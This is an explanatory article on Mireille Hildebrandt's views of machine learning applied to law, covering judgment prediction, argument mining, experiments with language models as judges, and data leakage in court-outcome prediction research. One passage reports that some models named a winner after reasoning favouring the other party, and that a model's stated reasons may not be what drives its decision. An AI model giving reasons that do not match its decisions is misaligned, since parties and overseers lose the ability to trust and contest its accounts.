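# Mireille Hildebrandt on artificial legal intelligence and predicting court decisions

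## What artificial legal intelligence is

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt uses the term "artificial legal intelligence" for machine learning applied to legal text. Machine learning is AI that gets better at a task by working through examples, whereas older software followed rules written by people. *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018) divides artificial legal intelligence into two uses. Judgment prediction, which Hildebrandt also calls quantified legal prediction, uses a trained model to output the likely result of a court case. Argument mining uses software to find the premises and conclusions in a legal text and the links between them.

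Hildebrandt is a Dutch lawyer and philosopher who has held a research professorship at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and a chair in the science faculty of Radboud University in Nijmegen. Much of her work is about how automated decisions affect the rule of law, the principle that the government is also subject to the law and that independent courts have the last word on what the law means.

Hildebrandt's main statement on the subject is *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, posted as a draft in June 2017 and published in the University of Toronto Law Journal in 2018. Simon Stern's *Introduction* (2018) to the journal's special issue traces it to a conference in Toronto on March 25, 2017. Hildebrandt calls the article a twin of her Chorley Lecture, published as *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (2016). In the lecture she argued that modern law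 depends on the printing press. Written text needs interpretation, interpretation invites dispute, and legal practice developed around both. Software that learns from data works on information and behaviour instead, and she warned lawyers not to assume that law would remain intact when the medium changed. In the 2018 article she examined what happens when such software processes legal texts.

The European Research Council then funded a team she led to pursue the question. The project, COHUBICOL ("Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law"), ran from 2019 to 2024 and brought lawyers in Brussels together with computer scientists in Nijmegen. According to VUB, her Brussels university, the team examined 30 typical legal technologies to see what functions each one offered and whether it could deliver them.

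### From jurimetrics to machine learning

Hildebrandt traces artificial legal intelligence back to an earlier wave of AI, then called jurimetrics, which she says treated logic as the only ingredient of a proper legal argument. A system of this kind uses rules that people have written down. One rule might be that a landlord may end a lease if the tenant owes three months' rent and the landlord has given notice. Someone enters the facts and the program deduces the answer. To counter this view of law, Hildebrandt cites the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who said that the life of the law was experience and not merely logic.

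Machine learning seems to meet Holmes's point, since it also relies on a kind of experience. In the Chorley Lecture, Hildebrandt quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's standard definition, which says that a program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For judgment prediction, E is a set of decided cases, T is predicting the outcome of a new one, and P might be the share of outcomes the program predicts correctly. Hildebrandt calls this "data-driven machine experience" and allows that it may be far more successful at predicting the content of the law in force.

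COHUBICOL lists four ways the newer systems differ from jurimetrics. They draw statistical inferences instead of relying on logic. Their results are not always predictable, even to their makers. They can process unstructured text and do not need a well-organised database. And they find patterns through repeated training and testing, instead of following decision trees that lawyers drew up, as the older programs did.

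Hildebrandt later developed this contrast into a distinction between code-driven and data-driven law. In *A New Hermeneutics for Computational Law* (2023), she defines a data-driven system as one that learns from training data and a code-driven system as one that does not. In slides from 2019, she calls data-driven systems inductive and code-driven systems deductive. Older expert systems are code-driven, and so is legislation that officials write as executable software.

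Hildebrandt (2020) points out in *Code-Driven Law* that real systems often mix data-driven and code-driven parts, and gives welfare fraud as an example. A data-driven model learns from past data which features correlate with fraud and gives each claimant a probability of fraud. Separate code then stops payments to anyone whose probability passes a threshold. The threshold is code-driven because someone fixed it in advance.

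### How a model predicts a judgment

Hildebrandt thinks lawyers should learn "the language of variables, functions, correlations, training sets" (quoted by Stern). These words have fairly plain meanings in a judgment prediction model.

The builders start by collecting past cases. Suppose they want to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights, will find a violation. Collecting these cases involves choices, several of which Hildebrandt lists in *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*. The builders can use published judgments alone or add the evidence and the parties' submissions, and they have to decide what to do about disputes that never reached a court.

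Next they label each case with its outcome, say 1 for a violation and 0 for none. They turn the text into numbers, called variables, for instance by recording which phrases occur in it. (Some models ignore the text and use the past votes of individual judges instead.) Then they choose a family of mathematical functions, called the hypothesis space, that could connect the variables to the labels. Training is the search within this space for the function that best fits the labelled cases.

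An invented example shows the arithmetic. Take a model that gives every phrase a weight, positive if the phrase tends to go with violations and negative if it tends to go with their absence. A new case contains two phrases that the model has weights for. "Held without access to a lawyer" adds +1.2, and "the domestic courts examined the complaint" adds −0.8. The sum is 0.4. To turn a sum into a probability, the model applies the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

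1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60

The output is a 60% chance of a violation. If the builders have set the cut-off at 50%, the model's prediction is "violation".

The weights come from training. Suppose this case had been a training case and the court had found a violation. The model gave 0.60 where the label was 1, so it was 0.40 too low. The training procedure raises the weight of each phrase in the case by a small fraction of that error. If the fraction is one tenth, +1.2 becomes +1.24 and −0.8 becomes −0.76, and the model would now give the case about 62%. The procedure repeats this over thousands of cases until the errors stop shrinking. None of this requires a legal reason why either phrase should matter. Modern language models have billions of weights, few of which correspond to a recognizable phrase, but their makers also train them by reducing errors step by step.

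A model can fit its training cases very well by learning patterns that appear in them only by chance, so the builders test it on cases they kept out of training. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test cases the model gets right. Accuracy is misleading when one outcome is much more common than the others. If 90 of 100 test cases ended in a violation, a model that outputs "violation" every time is 90% accurate, even though it can't distinguish violations from other cases.

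For this reason researchers usually report an F1 score as well. It combines precision, the share of the flagged cases that really were violations, with recall, the share of the real violations that the model flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If there are 40 violations in a test set and a model flags 50 cases, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 0.6 (30/50), its recall is 0.75 (30/40) and its F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible outcome. The model that always outputs "violation" has an F1 of 0.95 for violations and 0 for non-violations, so its macro-F1 is only 0.47. These scores measure forecasting only if the text of the test cases existed before the court decided them.

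### How software mines arguments

A model can predict a court's decisions without representing the court's reasoning. Argument mining aims to identify that reasoning. Here too, legal experts must first mark up a set of judgments by hand, before a model can learn to imitate their markup or anyone can check its output.

The software first splits the judgment into sentences or clauses and identifies those that belong to an argument. It then labels these as premises or conclusions. The University of Bologna's *Legal Analytics* page defines premises as the reasons a court offers and a conclusion as what those reasons are meant to establish. A premise can be factual, describing events in the case, or legal, stating a rule, precedent or principle. Next, the software predicts whether pairs of statements are linked, and whether one supports or attacks the other. It also classifies the type of argument,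 which researchers call the argument scheme, such as reasoning from a rule or from a precedent.

The University of Bologna page illustrates this with a passage from an EU judgment on state aid. The court says that a party's argument rests on a misreading of an earlier judgment, which in fact treats money from a compulsory levy as state resources, and it rejects that part of the appeal. The annotators mark the statement about the levy as a legal premise that argues from precedent. It supports the statement about the misreading, which supports the rejection. The annotators also mark the rejection as a premise, presumably because it is one step towards the ruling on the whole appeal, though a lay reader would probably call it a conclusion.

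Some of these labels are hard to apply consistently. The example follows the scheme of Demosthenes, a collection of 40 state aid judgments. *Legal Argument Mining* (2025), by Liepiņa, Galloni and colleagues, reports that two legal experts agreed almost perfectly on what was a premise or a conclusion (0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), but their agreement on whether an argument appealed to a principle was only 0.43. The collection also has only 160 conclusions, compared with 2,375 premises, so a model has few conclusions to learn from.

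### What the tools can offer

Liepiņa and colleagues surveyed 21 papers published since 2020. Seven used large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the rest used smaller text models that researchers train for one job. Liepiņa and colleagues praise the large language models in general terms. Annotated judgments are scarce because labelling them takes costly legal expertise, and a large language model can attempt the task from an instruction with few or no examples.

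In one study, legal-BERT, a small model trained on legal text, beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, particularly at identifying conclusions. Results changed with the wording of the prompt. On questions about the jurisdiction of US federal courts, models told to reason step by step often relied on outdated doctrine.

Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) later measured this in *LAMUS* by having models sort sentences from Texas criminal judgments into six classes: fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion and other. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, got 65% right from instructions alone and 76% when it had to justify each choice. It did worse with labelled examples in the prompt, reaching 46% at best. Further training on labelled sentences raised its accuracy to 85%. Wang and colleagues estimate that 19% of the human labels were wrong before they cleaned the data, so part of the difficulty lies in the categories.

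Koref, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, trained models on 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts. Their best models achieved a balanced F1 of 0.826 in finding paragraphs that contain arguments, and 0.775 in sorting the arguments into eight types, such as appeals to a statute's wording or purpose.

*Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) includes a test of four open models on 225 Italian tax rulings. The organisers expected telling premises from conclusions to be the easiest task, but most of the models did poorly on it. Their errors included misclassifying conclusions that open with "Preliminarmente" (as a preliminary matter) and premises containing "in definitiva" (ultimately), which suggests that they relied more on a sentence's wording than on its place in the argument.

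Scores in this range are good enough to help a researcher find relevant passages in thousands of rulings, but too low for a lawyer to rely on any single label without reading the labelled sentence. The models that produced them date from 2024 or earlier and most are small, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better.

Hildebrandt sees a use for such tools. Her draft said they "may contribute to better informed legal reasoning – if done well", a line Daithí Mac Síthigh singled out when he reviewed it for Jotwell in 2017. COHUBICOL likewise states that its goal is not to reject them. Lawyers have traditionally worked by close reading, choosing a limited set of texts and studying them in detail. Software adds what Hildebrandt, borrowing a term from the literary scholar Franco Moretti, calls "distant reading", a search through huge collections for patterns that no single reader would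 notice. She calls the efficiency this might bring "desperately needed", because the stock of binding legal text keeps growing, and leaves open whether lawyers can have it without knowing any machine learning.

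## Why Hildebrandt says that predicting a judgment is not judging

However useful such software may be to lawyers, Hildebrandt denies that it judges. In a passage of the 2018 article that Stern quotes, she separates "the mathematical simulation of legal judgment" from "legal judgment itself". Her argument has four steps:

1. Law works through speech acts, which are utterances that do something when people make them under the right conditions. A legal speech act changes someone's legal position, and this change is its legal effect.
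2. A court's ruling has legal effect because someone with the authority to decide gives it, together with reasons that others can challenge.
3. A model outputs a statistical association between features of a case and the outcomes of past cases.
4. The output therefore simulates a judgment and is not one.

### What a ruling does

The philosopher J. L. Austin drew attention to utterances that do things instead of describing them. John Searle added that such utterances create institutional facts, and the legal theorist Neil MacCormick applied the idea to the legal order as a whole. Hildebrandt names all three in *legal effect in computational law* (2020), a set of slides for her COHUBICOL project, and adds that modern law depends on speech acts in writing and print.

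She explains the idea there with three statements about fog. "This is a foggy day" describes the weather. "It is a foggy day, take a raincoat" is meant to influence somebody. The rule that drivers must allow for fog, and are liable if they fail to do so and cause harm, attaches a legal consequence to what a driver does.

An official who says "I declare you husband and wife" is creating a marriage, not reporting one. Hildebrandt says the legal effect of a contract of sale is to create two obligations, one to deliver and one to pay. These obligations are distinct from the delivery and payment themselves, and they exist even if the buyer never pays.

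A ruling works in the same way. Suppose a builder claims €10,000 from a customer who disputes the bill. If the court rules for the builder, the customer has to pay, and the state will collect the money if necessary. Hildebrandt treats this enforcement as part of law, though she thinks a system that relied on enforcement alone would be "administration, discipline, or simply a matter of violence". A model's forecast that the builder had a 60% or even a 99% chance of winning would not change the customer's legal position.

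### Why a ruling needs reasons

Hildebrandt calls modern law text-driven because, as she argued in the Chorley Lecture, written text gives rise to disagreement about its meaning. A speaker talking face to face can correct a listener who misunderstands, but the author of a written text, such as a legislature that has passed a statute, is not there to correct its readers.

Legal language adds to the disagreement. Lawyers say that terms such as "reasonableness" and "foreseeability" have an open texture, meaning that no definition settles in advance every case they might cover. If a rule required landlords to make repairs within "a reasonable time", two weeks might be reasonable for a cupboard door but not for the heating in January, and a tenant could argue as much. A programmer who turned "a reasonable time" into "14 days" would rule out that argument in advance. Hildebrandt calls ambiguity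 a feature of law, not a bug, because it lets people contest a reading that harms them and lets the law adjust to new circumstances.

Disputes still have to end, and a court ends them by deciding what the text means for the case at hand, and so also for later cases. Hildebrandt calls this closure. Since the text did not determine the answer, the court has constructed a reading and must give the parties reasons for choosing it over other readings. The court must also be independent, because if the government had the last word on the meaning of its own rules, Hildebrandt says, the result would be rule by law instead of the rule of law.

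### What a score leaves out

The invented model in the previous section arrived at a 60% chance of a human rights violation partly because it gave the phrase "held without access to a lawyer" a positive weight. Anyone can read that weight, but it only explains the score, not why the state should lose. A lawyer would say that a trial is unfair if the accused has no legal help. The model would give the phrase the same weight even if the phrase merely happened to be common in cases the state lost.

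The difference matters to anyone who wants to contest the result. The state's lawyers could object on statistical grounds that the builders estimated the weight badly, but not that the model had misread the Convention, because the model did not interpret it. In *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, her 2023 chapter of the COHUBICOL study, Pauline McBride makes the same point about tools that show which features of a case counted most towards a prediction. These tools report statistical significance but do not justify the prediction in terms of legal norms.

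Even a perfectly accurate prediction would not be a judgment. A court reporter who guessed every verdict correctly for 20 years would not have decided any of those cases. Hildebrandt told an audience at the EU's Court of Justice, in *A Typology of Legal Technologies* (2023), that the point in law is "to get the outcome right for the right reasons".

Argument mining looks like a harder case for Hildebrandt, since its output consists of reasons, but those reasons are the court's. In the state aid example from Bologna, a model that labels the statement about the levy as a legal premise is correct if the court used the statement that way, even if the court's argument is bad. The court, by contrast, is committed to its reasons and has to stand by them if a party says it is wrong about the levy. Hildebrandt follows MacCormick in treating law as an "argumentative" discipline, according to the Jotwell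 review. Finding an argument is not the same as making one, though a lawyer who copies a mined argument into a brief does make it and has to answer for it.

### Authority and ability

The word "simulation" covers two claims here, and they need different evidence.

One argument is that a model's output lacks authority because no law gives it legal effect. This is true, but it has little to do with machines. A retired judge who writes a flawless opinion on a pending case has not judged it either, and a legislature could give a model's output legal effect by statute. Hildebrandt knows this, and asks in *Code-Driven Law* when a fully automated decision counts as a valid decision of a competent public body. Her project, COHUBICOL, puts the word "law" in inverted commas in its writing on data-driven law, and its *data driven law* explains that one of the project's core research questions is whether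 the output could or should have legal effect.

The other claim, about ability, is that a model cannot weigh rival readings of the law and justify one of them, which is the work that entitles a court to its authority. In COHUBICOL's 2021 slides *The Nature of Rules Inferred by Way of ALI*, Hildebrandt gives a philosophical reason for this. Human judges, she says, have to find their way through a world much like that of the people they judge, while computing systems have no such world and depend on the traces of ours.

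### Human decisions without reasons

Stern raises the problem that human officials make some administrative decisions so perfunctorily that the results are hard to tell from a model's output. The people affected can usually challenge these decisions, at least in theory, but the bland wording may discourage many from asking what the decisions are based on.

A benefits office might reject an applicant by writing only "you do not meet the conditions". The applicant learns about as much from this as from a score. But the letter has legal effect, and on appeal somebody must defend it by naming the condition and the evidence, whereas someone who challenges the score can get only more statistics. This advantage is only as useful as the appeal, so an applicant who is too discouraged to appeal gains nothing from it.

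In her chapter, McBride unintentionally supports Stern. To show what is wrong with results that lack reasons, she reproduces the bare order from a human rights case, *Toivanen v Finland*. The order gives other people no guidance on how to behave and no hint of why the court decided as it did, so it is hard to contest or review. But human judges wrote that order. If a bare result is objectionable, it is also objectionable when it comes from an official, so Hildebrandt's demand for reasons applies to all decisions and doesn't distinguish people from machines. Stern also suggests that automation might come first to fields that already seem opaque, or too trivial to need careful justification, in which case the decisions that officials now explain worst would be the easiest to automate.

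### Volokh's test and McBride's reply

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, argues that we need not ask how a machine reaches its result. Just as a program that reliably diagnoses illness is a good diagnostician, he argues, a program that reliably writes sound opinions is a good judge.

Volokh proposes a blind test. A program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts assesses the work without knowing whose it is. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. For judging, the criterion is persuasion. Volokh thinks that a program able to write persuasive briefs has most of what it needs to be a judge, since it could write the best argument for each possible result and then choose the most persuasive. He would have it draft opinions for human judges first, and if they kept adopting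 its drafts, it could start to decide cases itself.

Volokh is closer to Hildebrandt than his paper's title suggests. He expects AI judges to give "explanatory opinions and not just bottom-line results", so the 60% score would not meet his standard either. He also thinks the change would probably require amendments to the federal and state constitutions, so he in effect accepts that a persuasive text has no legal effect until the law grants it. But he denies that how a machine works is a reason to withhold that legal effect.

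McBride answers him by assuming, for the sake of argument, that machines do produce trustworthy results with proper legal justifications. If they then replaced all human judges, people would give up the practice of judging, and lawyers would study what the machine was likely to output. She argues that people who no longer take part in a practice cannot evaluate work by its standards. Society would be unable to tell whether the machine was still trustworthy, so it would lose much of its power to contest the results. It would also have given up one of the checks on arbitrary power.

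This is a good reply to Volokh's test in particular, because the test needs a panel. The first panel would have grown up with human courts, but a panel formed thirty years after the last human judge retired would have learned what a sound opinion is from the machine's own opinions.

But the reply works only against replacing human judges entirely, as McBride says herself. If machines decided small claims and humans heard the appeals, or if humans kept deciding a random sample of every kind of case, both the practice and the standard would survive. She may also overstate how much evaluation depends on doing. Law professors criticise rulings competently without having sat as judges, although they learned how from rulings that human judges wrote. And the reply gives a reason to refuse machines authority even if they have the ability to judge, but it does not show that a machine's opinion would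 be a mere simulation.

### When language models decide cases

McBride also made a claim about ability. She wrote in 2023 that data-driven systems could not link their results to legally relevant justifications, and she called this a significant obstacle to their use in legal decisions. Language models now write reasoned opinions. Eric Posner, a law professor at Chicago, said in a lecture in April 2026 that they are polished, coherent and hard to tell from those of human judges, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

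A Stanford study used a test similar to Volokh's blind panel. Sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law, then graded human and AI answers without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, as Ellsworth Toohey reported in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (2026). But the professors were grading explanations for students, not decisions in a dispute.

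In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges, but had OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, decide the case. The case was an appeal in a war crimes trial. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. The federal judges did the opposite, while law students in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran then tried to make the model act more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The sample of judges was small, with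 31 spread over four versions of the case, and in his lecture Posner described the effect of sympathy on them as marginal. He also described a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and made some errors, while the models made no errors.

These results don't fit neatly with Hildebrandt's account. In her history, machine learning brought a kind of experience to a field that had relied on logic, yet the language model followed the rules more strictly than the judges did. Posner attributes this to models learning from the "official story" that judges tell in their opinions, which leaves out much of what influences their decisions.

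Posner and Saran recognise that whether the model judged worse than the judges is a question about law more than about AI. Someone who thinks that a judge should apply precedent regardless of who the defendant is will prefer the model. The philosopher Janna van Grunsven would not, because she argues in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (2026) that judging involves seeing the person in court as someone with a life that matters, and that artificial legal intelligence threatens this. But she grants that human judges often fail to see people this way. In the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect, she notes, employers won 92% of the court cases.

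A judge must also respond to the parties' arguments without simply siding with the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether language models can do this, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Human judges had disagreed in all of them, so neither answer was plainly wrong. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total. Twenty model set-ups then judged about 24,000 trials, each with one argument per side from two different advocates.

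Because Suttle and Lillis assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should win half the time against any other if only the merits of the case matter. The stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on which model judged. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among the judges less affected by the advocate's skill, with a range of 66% to 79% for that pairing. A smaller effect doesn't always mean better judging, since some models may have been less affected only because they couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones.

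This is a difficulty for Volokh, who wants the machine to choose the result it can support most persuasively. Such a judge would favor whichever side can afford the better brief. But good advocates also sway human judges, and all the judges in these trials were models, so the figures don't show that people would do better.

Suttle and Lillis also noticed that a model occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning that favored the other. Posner worries more generally that the reasons a model gives may not be what drives its decision. If so, the model doesn't decide for the reasons it gives, which is roughly what Hildebrandt means by simulation. But Posner also says that human judges' published reasons often differ from their motives. Legal systems tolerate this because a published reason can be tested and overturned whatever the judge's motive was. A model's reasons can be tested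 in the same way.

The experiments therefore weaken the third step of Hildebrandt's argument. A language model works by statistical association, but its output can now include an interpretation of the law, not only a score, and a lawyer can challenge that interpretation on legal grounds. McBride's denial that such systems can supply legal justifications is out of date, at least for appeals where the facts are already given. Both Judge AI and the trials of Suttle and Lillis gave the models a written account of the facts, and neither tested whether a model can decide which witness to believe.

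The first two steps are unaffected, because none of these decisions bound anyone. If one had been binding, somebody would have had to answer for the choice of model. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports on 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems about whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side would be fully compensated. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A court that adopted either model would be taking a position on contract law before it had heard a case.

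Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, describe a "simulated judgments" model, in which a language model helps write the opinion but a human judge controls the decision and remains responsible for it. The reasons may come from the machine, but they have no legal effect until the judge adopts them.

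## Whether the systems predict court decisions

In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras, Dimitrios Tsarapatsanis and colleagues published *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*. Their model processed the text of a case and output whether the court had found a violation. It was right 79% of the time on average. They had picked equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The model used the 2,000 most common phrases of one to four words, and clusters of phrases that tended to appear in similar contexts. One news headline was about whether AI could replace judges and lawyers.

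Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, objected that the model had not predicted anything. The text it used came from the judgments, mainly from "Circumstances", a summary of the facts that the court writes and releases with the decision. Pasquale and Cashwell compare this to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast yesterday from a report of what was on the judge's plate.

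Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that they used published judgments on the assumption that these are similar enough to the earlier applications and briefs to stand in for them. They argued that the court has to summarise the facts neutrally, that it has limited powers to find facts, and that the parties mostly argue about what the facts mean in law. Pasquale and Cashwell reply that almost any judge who writes an opinion knows which version of the facts will support it, and can highlight the helpful facts and leave out the awkward ones.

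### How a court's account of the facts gives away the result

Medvedeva and McBride (2023) explain in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that the facts of a dispute emerge during the litigation. Each side tells its own version and revises it in answer to the other's, and witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. If the parties disagree about what happened, the court has to decide whom to believe. It then records only the facts that matter under the legal rules it considers relevant.

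Suppose a prisoner says that guards beat him, and the government says that he fell in the shower. Before the judgment, his lawyer has only the two accounts and perhaps a doctor's note. If the court believes the prisoner, its judgment will probably describe his injuries in detail and say little about the alleged fall. A model trained on such judgments could learn, correctly, that long descriptions of injuries go with findings of a violation. But the lawyer couldn't use this pattern to predict the decision, because the court writes its description only after it has decided.

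Contini, Minissale and Bergman Blix describe this kind of selection in *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* (2024). They followed Italian judges and prosecutors through 80 criminal cases and observed 47 deliberations. The judges and prosecutors broke each story into pieces and gradually reduced it to the legally relevant events.

Researchers call this problem leakage, meaning that a model's input contains information that would not be available when someone needs a real prediction. Some leakage is obvious, such as a statement in a summary that a claim "succeeds". The detailed description of the prisoner's injuries would be a subtler case, and much harder to remove.

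### Three tasks called prediction

The word "prediction" causes part of the confusion. In machine learning, it can mean any label that a model gives to a case it has not seen before, even if the case ended years ago. A lawyer who asks for a prediction wants to know about the future. *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) therefore divides the research into outcome identification, outcome-based categorisation and outcome forecasting.

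Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a published judgment. A keyword search is sometimes enough. Petrova, Armour and Lukasiewicz, in *Extracting Outcomes from Appellate Decisions in US State Courts*, used a system to label 250,000 decisions according to whether the appeal court had affirmed or reversed the ruling below.

In outcome-based categorisation, a model sorts past judgments by outcome, using text that the court wrote with the decision. Researchers try to remove the outcome itself from that text. The study by Aletras and colleagues is an example. Such work may help show which facts tend to go with which outcomes.

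Outcome forecasting uses only material that existed before the decision. JURI Says, a website that Medvedeva developed during her doctorate, forecasts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. According to COHUBICOL, it uses documents called communicated cases. These summarise applicants' complaints, and the court publishes them when it asks a government to respond.

Categorising judgments is not forecasting, even when the outcome has been deleted from the text. In 2017 Sulea and colleagues masked French rulings so that the case descriptions revealed as little as possible about the outcome, and wrote that this simulated what a lawyer would know before entering court. Medvedeva and McBride report that the model was 99% accurate. COHUBICOL objects, in the entry *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain* in its catalogue of legal technologies, that a real prediction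 would have to start from briefs, evidence and arguments.

### How many studies forecast anything

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers on predicting court decisions, published between 2014 and August 2023. Only 12 used data suitable for forecasting, and only 7 of those used text. Three more might have qualified, but their data were private.

The papers with suitable data also reported much lower scores. Only one of the text-based studies exceeded 70% accuracy. It reached 75% using the same communicated cases as JURI Says, and a later study with similar but fewer data reached 65% to 68%. Models that worked from American plaintiffs' claims or complaints reached 67% and 61%. Experts have coded each US Supreme Court case by hand on 240 variables, and two models that used these variables instead of text were right 70% of the time.

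McBride worked at COHUBICOL, and Medvedeva was a postdoc there when she defended her doctorate in 2022, according to COHUBICOL's *Medvedeva defends her PhD on Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decision* (2022). The survey, however, lists her at Leiden University. The survey is their evidence rather than Hildebrandt's, but Hildebrandt draws on Medvedeva's research. In *Law, Prediction and Uncertainty*, her slides for a workshop before the defence, Hildebrandt cites Medvedeva for the point that a supposed prediction can turn out to be a description based on later information.

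Medvedeva had tested the effect of leakage directly in 2021, while at the University of Groningen. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues trained the same types of model twice on the same cases, once using the facts section of the final judgment and once using the communicated case, which the court often publishes years before it decides. On 540 cases that the court decided in 2019, a language model called H-BERT had a macro-F1 of 0.92 with the facts from the judgments and 0.64 with the facts available beforehand. With the earlier facts, its forecasts were right 65% of the time, while always answering "violation" would have been right 58% of the time.

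They repeated the test for other years, training each time only on earlier cases. H-BERT's macro-F1 scores were:

| Year of decision | Facts from the final judgment | Facts available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The widely cited figures for 2019 show the largest gap of the five years. In the three years before, the gap was a little over half as large, and in 2020 it reversed. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a reason, such as a change in the court's policies or in the length of its judgments, but found none.

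Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole gap either, because a communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while the facts in a judgment also reflect the government's. A model given a summary of both sides, written before the decision, might well have scored higher than 0.64. Medvedeva and colleagues ruled out the greater length of judgments as an explanation. When they cut the facts from the judgments to the length of the communicated cases, a simpler model did about as well as before.

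Even a true forecast can come too late for the person who needs it. The court communicates only about 15% to 20% of applications, and in 2020 it dismissed 37,289 as inadmissible and decided 1,901. Someone deciding whether to apply has no communicated case to give the model. Medvedeva and McBride therefore want researchers to say who would use a system and when, and to test it on the information that person would have at the time. An applicant whose case the court has already communicated could use a forecast to decide whether to settle.

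### What happens when researchers remove the clues

Researchers often have only finished judgments to work with because they can't get documents from before the decision. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) examined how much leakage matters in that situation in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages. Language models had reduced each judgment to a short summary of the facts and a description of each claim, such as "discrimination due to age". The task was to say whether the claimant had won, lost or got some other result, such as an order to submit more evidence.

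The main model gave weights to 5,000 common three-word phrases. DeepSeek, a language model, picked out 200 phrases, such as "claimant failed to", that seemed to reveal the outcome. Watson and colleagues then tested the model with and without those phrases, and asked legal experts to predict the outcomes from the same summaries.

| Who or what made the prediction | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
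| Model with only the 200 revealing phrases | 0.561 |
| Full model, with the 200 phrases deleted from the test cases | 0.609 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |
| Legal experts | about 0.51 |

A model using only the 200 phrases scored not far below the full model, yet a model without them did almost as well. Both results are possible if the other 4,800 phrases carry much of the same information. Watson and colleagues conclude that prediction from published judgments remains feasible, provided that researchers treat the texts as potentially contaminated and check them for clues. *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* (2026), by Felix Steffek, one of those colleagues, presents anticipating legal consequences as the best thing that AI can do in law.

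The experiment supports their conclusion only in part. The summaries still came from finished judgments, so deleting phrases left the court's selection of facts in place. In the prisoner's case, even if researchers deleted every phrase that reveals the ruling, a model could still learn from the long description of his injuries.

A law professor and a doctoral student each judged whether 30 phrases were clues, without seeing DeepSeek's answers, and they agreed on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the student on 67% and with the professor on 53%. One phrase it flagged, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a common wage claim, which a worker would know before any hearing. The list of 200 therefore probably includes some harmless phrases and misses some revealing ones. If so, the score of 0.561 overstates the effect of leakage alone, and the score of 0.616 may still depend on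 leakage.

The experts' low score does not show that the model reasons better than they do, and Watson and colleagues do not claim that it does. The experts were doctoral students specialising in employment law, and the model had learned from 32,030 labelled claims. But other people have also done badly at this kind of task. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, had 41 students read the facts sections of human rights judgments about the right to a fair trial and say whether the court had found a violation. They were right 51% of the time, and the law students who had studied the court did no better than the computer science students. Legal training does not seem to teach people to see what models find in these texts.

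### Forecasts from the record of a pending case

*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that uses filings and court orders instead of finished judgments. It covers 835,190 of these documents from 102,721 civil cases in 12 US states. After each filing, the model gave the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases, won 22% and settled 34%.

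Lera and colleagues took three precautions against leakage. They removed the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. When the model compared a case with similar ones, or used the past record of a judge or law firm, it could draw only on cases that had ended before that case began. They also trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%.

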